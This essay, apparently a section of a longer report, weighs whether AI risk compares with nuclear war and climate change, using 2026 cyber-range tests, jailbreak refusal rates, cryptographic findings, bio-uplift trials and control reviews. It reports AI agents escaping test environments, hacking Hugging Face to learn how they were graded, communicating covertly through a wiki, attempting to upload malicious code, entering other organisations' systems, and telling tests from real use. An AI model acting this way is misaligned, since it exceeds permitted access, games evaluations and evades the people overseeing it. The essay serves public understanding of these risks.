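*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. Both successful models are general-purpose systems, not specialised hacking tools. During the runs, they tested guesses and built or repaired their own software. AISI had not seen such original security research in its earlier ranges.

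Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds. One that solved only 78% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of solving all twelve. A larger uncertainty is that all 23 successes were on the same network, and several conditions there favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
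- The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the security updates released since September 2026.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into its outer computers.

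The missing security team and the router mistake probably matter most. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, in which a competent team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. The router mistake makes it impossible to tell from the runs how often the models would have got through the outer layer. In other ways, the range may have been harder than a real target, because it had no careless employees and none of the forgotten old machines that make many company networks easy to enter. AISI added that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

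In another set of tests, which used real systems, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is a large improvement within one model generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

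OpenAI rates its models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that it has said in advance require stronger safeguards. Its "Critical" rating is above "High". In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

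In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By early September it said that Astra had, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. AISI thinks its results support the rating for both models. Apart from the router mistake, the results fit the second part of the definition fairly well. They are much weaker evidence for the first part, because the test used one simulated company and the definition refers to "many" real critical systems.

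Members of the public do not get the model that AISI tested, because the released version has its safeguards on. In OpenAI's own tests, which used jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer with a probability of

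1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and getting an answer does not complete an attack. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The safeguards reduce misuse but do not rule it out.

### From a break-in to mass deaths

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories gain from the alarm because they sell both AI and security products, but AISI's results make the warning hard to dismiss.

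Cyberattacks have probably already killed a small number of people. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that hospital disruption from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. In London, an attack on the blood-testing company Synnovis in June 2024 delayed results, and the hospital trust later named the delay as one of several factors in a patient's death. NotPetya, a Russian military attack that spread around the world within a day in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage but no known deaths.

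An attack that killed several million people, Chin's threshold for a global catastrophe, would have to cut off power, water or food across large regions and keep them off while engineers worked to restore them. Zero Energy imitates a company's office network, not an electricity grid, and AISI gave the models a narrow goal. The test supports the claim that an AI system can get into a well-defended network cheaply, but it was not designed to measure how much lasting physical damage an attacker could then do.

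### Weaknesses in the cryptography of the internet

A break-in harms one organisation at a time, but a flaw in cryptography could expose everyone who relies on the same method, because only a few methods are used to keep payments secret and to check that software updates are genuine.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time.

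More serious findings followed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but wrote that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

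The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true, since a weakness may endanger secrets that governments need to keep for decades without affecting an ordinary bank customer this month. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

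This discovery concerns real systems, unlike the break-ins on AISI's range. But a mathematical weakness still has to be turned into an attack, and the harm will depend on whether hospitals, banks and governments replace the old methods before somebody else finds the same flaw. Outsiders cannot judge how urgent the replacement is without knowing which algorithms are affected.

### Help with biological weapons

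Of the three routes, a contagious biological weapon has the clearest precedent for mass death, because natural diseases have killed on that scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. Tests of AI systems are meant to measure uplift, or how much a system adds to what a person could do without it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct public test, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus.

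Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

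The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists. Many models had scored well on written biology tests by then, so the trial also showed that such scores poorly predict what people can do in a laboratory with AI help. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, and no direct evidence about models released more than a year later.

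Anthropic's judgements on its newer models are less reassuring. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached its lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with novel kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

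Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company has strict biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his comments, which were a reply to a critic. According to Last Week in AI (2026), one of these safeguards sends biology requests to an older model if Opus 5.5's filters flag them.

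Hong's trial and Anthropic's ratings are compatible, because the trial measured how much old models helped novices, while the ratings are a developer's judgement about when to take precautions with new ones. A company can sensibly treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is. Amodei's remark suggests that newer trials found uplift, but his word "concerning" is too vague to compare with the 1.4 from 2025.

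A person who succeeded in the laboratory would still not have a weapon that could kill millions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to kill people with biological agents. Those attempts failed, and in 1995 it killed 13 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway using nerve gas. AI might help a later group avoid some of those failures. No ethical experiment could test the whole process, from planning an attack to causing an epidemic, so estimates of this risk will continue to depend on tests of separate steps.

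### Would today's systems escape human control?

An AI system could escape control only if it could evade its overseers, tended to do so, and had enough access to computers, money or equipment to keep going when they tried to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities to do this. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which weakens reassuring test results because a model that recognises a test might behave well only while it lasts.

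The review came out before AISI's results on hardened networks and before developers disclosed most of the year's accidents. Newer evidence comes from those accidents and from outside checks on one company.

In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The model that became GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

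The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases, and it found a fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that released versions have. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

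Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed some records, including the one with the fourth case, so the company widened it to about 481 million. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known cases and nothing else as bad.

Four cases in 481 million records would be a misleading measure of the danger, since the vast majority of the records showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. The search also relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by other models. The search probably would have caught anything as blatant as the known cases, but it is weaker evidence about subtler behaviour.

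People disagree about what the incidents mean. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that they were best explained by the faulty setup, not by misaligned goals, but later backed away from that letter, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz relays. The company's first explanation has some merit, because the testers had asked the models to attack computers and had wrongly told them that the computers were not real. A human security tester in that position might also have broken into the wrong company, but a careful one would have looked for signs that the target was real and stopped on finding them.

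On either reading, the incidents showed that AI agents can enter the systems of real organisations that nobody had chosen as targets, and that developers sometimes fail to contain them. A mistaken attack during a test is not evidence that an AI is trying to stay out of human control, which would be a further step. The accidents also spanned more than one month. Last Week in AI reported that OpenAI had disclosed nine "misalignment incidents" in September. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety.

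### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, gives the fullest public argument that present-day systems are unlikely to escape control. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows of would do little expected harm, and that any severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the damage if some of this were wrong. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

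METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

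The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions. Their verdict was not flattering, so Anthropic had more reason to veto it than it would have had with a favourable one.

If the main reason for calling the risk low is that models have limited ability, that reason weakens with each more capable model. Controls that contain a model are reassuring only while the model can't get around them, and AISI's results suggest that models became much better at doing so between July and December. The review does not cover Claude Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's Astra models, so applying its conclusion to them would require new evidence.

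In November, METR published a second review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which could shorten the time before much more capable systems arrive.

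OpenAI's evidence on control is more hopeful. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permitted tasks. Cotra cautions that with all such results, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A low rating from any of these organisations is therefore an informed judgement, without the decades of measurement that support an estimate of global warming.

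### The six respects of comparison

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Attacks are common; no measured chance of one that kills millions | No measured figure | "Low" for Anthropic's July models, in METR's judgement |
| Worst-case harm | Long failure of power, water or food supply over large regions | A pandemic | Permanent, and possibly the death of everyone |
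| Mechanism | Tests show the break-in, not the mass deaths | A trial measured help with some laboratory work | Agents have left test environments, but have not been shown able to stay free |
| Observed harm | Unauthorised access to real systems | Blocked attempts at misuse | No lasting loss of control |
| Speed | Hours to break in; damage can spread within a day | Weeks to months for an epidemic to spread | Unknown; could be sudden or gradual |
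| Reversibility | Engineers can usually rebuild systems | Nobody can recall a contagious disease, but medicine can limit it | None in the worst case, by definition |

Most of the evidence from outside simulations comes from the accidental break-ins and the cryptographic weaknesses. AI has taken over a hardened network only in a simulation. The biological weapons trial took place in a real laboratory but stopped far short of a weapon. The worst-case row describes what each route might lead to, but no test has shown that a present-day system could cause any of those outcomes.

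As far as public records show, nobody has died from an AI-made biological weapon, an AI system that escaped control or a cyberattack carried out by AI. This is least certain for cyberattacks, because criminals already use AI and deaths from cyberattacks can be hard to detect. Researchers found that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had led to deaths only by comparing death rates among thousands of patients. If AI helped with a similar attack, a few additional deaths could go unnoticed.

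AI has been involved in deaths in other ways. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and several families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Armed forces use AI to help choose targets, but commanders intend to kill, and nobody knows how many of the dead would have lived without the software. Outside war, the known deaths linked to AI are far fewer than the roughly 200,000 a year that warming may already cause through heat, and fewer than either atomic bomb killed in 1945.

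## Why do many hold that AI is not in the same class, and what is the reply?

Sceptics reject the comparison of AI with nuclear war and climate change for several reasons. Some regard an AI catastrophe as conjecture. Others think that software lacks the physical means to cause one, or that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it. Others object to the discussion itself because they think it distracts from harm that AI already does. Some of these objections apply only to today's systems, and the tests and accidents of 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

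### Existing dangers and a conjectured one

When CAIS published its statement in 2023, Tim Miller, then co-director of a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, called it "ridiculous" to treat AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that pandemics had happened, the climate was changing and countries had nuclear weapons, so all three "can happen tomorrow". He said the idea of a superintelligent AI that formed its own goals and decided to destroy humanity was speculation. On Twitter he added that the most powerful AI anyone knew how to build only predicted sequences of words.

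Miller is still right about the record of observed harm, since no AI system has killed people on a mass scale. His remark about predicting words is no longer convincing. Developers still begin by training language models to predict text, but that turned out to be a poor guide to what the models could do. In 2026 such models broke into a hardened simulated network and, by accident, into the systems of real companies.

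Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who had signed the statement, replied in the same article that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated". That is no longer true, since the European Union has passed an AI law, and it didn't address the charge of speculation. More usefully, Goldstein also wanted regulators to watch for particular dangerous abilities: hacking computers, deceiving users, changing people's beliefs and making complex plans. Testers can check for these, so part of the conjecture can be tested, and they have now found a strong ability to hack computers.

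The objection that a dangerous technology doesn't exist yet holds only until somebody builds it. Yann LeCun, who told Axios that doom was much less likely than nuclear war, has an argument that would hold for longer. In a 2024 post, he compared urgent worry about controlling superhuman AI to someone in 1925 worrying about how to control airliners that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such an aircraft safe in 1925, because its workings were still unknown.

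Airliners became safe largely because investigators learned from each crash. That method requires failures small enough to learn from, and people who worry about superintelligence doubt that its first serious failure would be small. The accidents of 2026 partly support LeCun, because they gave developers a warning while doing little harm, but they don't show that every later failure will also come with a warning.

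The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concedes more about future machines than Miller did. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is his September 2026 response to a television interview with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Marcus accepts that AI will presumably become superintelligent one day. But he argues that even if such machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers the best attempt to be *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but found its explanation weak. He also thinks that people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know very little about how wars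 work.

Yudkowsky usually answers with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, being unable to explain how a superior AI would defeat us is no reason to think we are safe.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the missing story as proof of safety, but the analogy assumes a lot. Chess programs have beaten people in countless games under fixed rules, with both players starting with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with control of nearly all the power stations, factories, armies and off switches. Marcus is asking whether intelligence could make up for that, and chess can't settle the question. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle it either, because he is asking about the steps that would follow a break-in.

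### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, tried to work out those steps. Its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three means an AI might use: nuclear weapons, diseases and changes to the climate.

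The team judged that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would send less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

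The team found diseases harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion would require a death rate of about 99.99994%. The team decided someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them another way.

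Warming from carbon dioxide would also leave survivors, because people could retreat towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Nobody could release that much by accident. The world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, and at that rate 300 million tonnes would take more than 30,000 years. An AI would need an enormous chemical industry and would have to hide its purpose.

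Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people once society began to collapse

The attempt would fail without all four, but the team thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) sums up the findings as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people gave it the goal, the access and the power to decide.

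Both sides have quoted the study, because it neither established a threat nor excluded one. Its standard, that a danger must be able to kill everyone, was so demanding that even nuclear war would not meet it, since RAND expected survivors even after every warhead had exploded. The study is good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about with known means, but weak evidence against a global catastrophe. It does not cover existential catastrophes in which people survive but never regain control of their future. It also provides little evidence about weapons that nobody has thought of yet, which many who fear superintelligence worry about most.

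*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI that had taken control of the world would not need to act quickly, because people would probably never get control back. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology once the killers were in power. This weakens RAND's point about isolated communities, since they could not hide for centuries from a ruler who wanted them dead. But the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step with the least evidence.

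Other sceptics argue that AI needs people too much to destroy them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, pointed out in 2023 that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks. An AI could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics was developing much more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. An AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would presumably understand this and look after humanity. One of the four authors was a vice president at Google, which sells AI, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

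Dependence on a species protects it from deliberate extinction but does not guarantee it decent treatment. Farmers depend on their cattle, and cattle are in no danger of dying out. An AI that relied on human labour would have reason to keep workers alive, but also to control them. That protection would end once the work was automated, so the argument does not apply to future systems beyond that point.

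The 2026 results show that models have become much better at getting control of computers, which is part of the second of RAND's four conditions. The fourth condition is a long way off, because no present system could run the industries it depends on without people. The claim that software lacks the physical means to kill everyone therefore still holds for present-day AI. But this limit was never much protection against people who use AI to kill, because they can carry out the physical steps themselves.

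### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who challenged the CAIS signatories in 2023, later developed a broader objection with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their objection, set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, concerns how societies take up new technology. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control.

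They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then adopt the products and learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a cleverer model removes few of them. A model might find a promising drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see that the delay is harmful.

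*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in September 2025, applies this to safety. They hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that this gives society many chances to step in. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They therefore argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that a reader can consistently accept either this part of their case or the economic part without the other.

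The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The reply disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

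Slow adoption is also stronger evidence that AI's benefits will arrive slowly than that its dangers will. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can use AI, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital needs none of these. Developers also use their own models before anyone else can buy them. The average speed of adoption across an economy may therefore be a poor guide to the worst that a single user or laboratory could do with AI.

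Several accidents in 2026 happened during testing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, unless a developer's own tests count as deployment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In other evaluations, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki website to communicate with each other, although they were not supposed to, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

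The two authors call their response a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who largely treat the incidents as a crisis of alignment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a simpler security explanation. She said OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet, and that the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. If she is right, people could have controlled the model but failed to do so. That would support the view that control needs no scientific breakthrough, but undermine the suggestion that it is easy.

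Their position on self-improving AI has also changed. In 2025 the two saw little need to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. They believed that researchers were nowhere close to it and that obstacles outside the laboratory would limit its effects anyway. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, and said he was not losing sleep over it. In November the two and a colleague announced a new research organisation to measure progress towards it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and want resilience to become central to managing the risks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the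 papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. METR's November review of Anthropic was less reassuring about this.

"AI as Normal Technology" covers future systems, including some far more advanced than today's, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after that. They describe the outcome they consider the median and give no probabilities, which limits how much their framework can contribute to a comparison with nuclear war. For every year since 1945, the median forecast would have been that no nuclear war would happen, and it would have been correct. People fear nuclear war because of the small chance that such a forecast is wrong. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the most likely future of AI, less likely futures could still justify the comparison.

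### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it drives countries to compete over AI, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The image also lets executives and engineers dominate a discussion that should include the people AI harms now, such as through biased decisions or mistaken facial recognition. The philosophers Huw Price and Matthew Connolly replied that the editors had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong.

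The complaint returned in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). Philip Ball, a science writer, believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, but he objects that journalists didn't question them hard enough. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's model, and nobody asked whether he had any other evidence. Meanwhile, Ball writes, fraud, child abuse images, deepfakes and the copying of artists' work urgently need laws. He adds that phrases such as "gone rogue" shift the blame from the company that ran a careless test to the software.

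Other writers make this charge against company heads. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complains that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talk as though they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

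Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. All of them then answered questions about how much various risks of AI worried them.

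The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about extinction. The researchers had no obvious wish to defend warnings of extinction. One of them, Emma Hoes, called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" in an announcement that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes.

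An anecdote in Barrett's article fits this result better than it fits his own argument. At a meeting with their member of Congress in New Jersey, his neighbours asked about both the resources that data centres use and self-improving machines taking over the world.

The experiments refute the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people who hear about doom stop caring about anything else. They don't test a form that is harder to refute. Reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage, and people give nothing up by answering a survey. Richards and colleagues were worried about scarcer resources, namely the limited number of laws governments can pass each year, funders' budgets and researchers' time. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

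There is some evidence that lawmakers can also deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, and it addressed discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. The European Union's AI law also covers both kinds of risk. However, nobody can say how much stronger the rules on present harms would have been without the extinction debate.

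Even if the distraction claim were entirely true, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not to think it unlikely. Suspicion about motives does not show that extinction is unlikely either, because a company may profit from a warning that is correct. Marcus makes this point better than most sceptics because he separates the question of motives from the question of risk. He believes that many people at the leading companies sincerely fear their own technology, that their fears have made those companies richer and more powerful, and that they are wrong about extinction.

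### Is the bomb the wrong comparison?

Some writers accept that AI could threaten civilisation but think nuclear war is a misleading model of how it would do so. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), proposes nuclear winter as a better one. Comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages people to think in terms of total destruction or none, a habit the article blames for some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. Nuclear winter would spread through weather, harvests and trade in complex, unpredictable ways. The article argues that AI is already causing disruption that spreads like this, through disinformation, polarising social media and fake images that weaken democracy.

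The analogy works well in that the damage from AI would depend on how institutions responded, just as the Rutgers famine estimates depend heavily on whether countries keep trading food. It fails in that scientists can use a climate model to calculate how much a given amount of soot would lower the temperature, but have no comparable way to calculate what a given amount of disinformation would do to a democracy. The comparison therefore describes a possible pattern of harm but gives no evidence about its size.

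Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more exact version in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that seizes control. An accumulative risk ends in collapse only after smaller harms have weakened society, and the trigger might be an event that a healthier society would have survived.

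Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. To show how this could work with AI, she describes an imaginary 2040 in which personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, people who cannot tell real evidence from fake are less likely to trust a government trying to handle mass unemployment. No AI system in this scenario has to be superintelligent or to want anything.

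The distinction also changes the debate about distraction. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of bias in AI, differed from his and were not as "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some harms Gebru studies may be early stages of an existential catastrophe, and reducing them would also reduce the risk of that catastrophe.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as a model of accumulative risk, in contrast to nuclear war, which a few people with central control over the weapons could start. Before the crash of 2008, banks had gradually reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the weakness caused no failures that might have led to stricter rules. Then the system reached a point where one shock spread everywhere. Regulators now run stress tests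 to calculate whether banks would survive an imagined crisis. Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar tests of their vulnerability to AI.

Nobody has yet developed such tests, and this is the main weakness of the accumulative view. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and estimate where some tipping points lie. No equivalent measure exists for how much AI has weakened a society, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical threshold to others. Societies also repair themselves. The banking system recovered after 2008, at great cost. For an accumulative catastrophe to happen, damage would have to exceed repair for many years and then become permanent. So this kind of AI risk resembles climate change in form, but far less evidence supports it.

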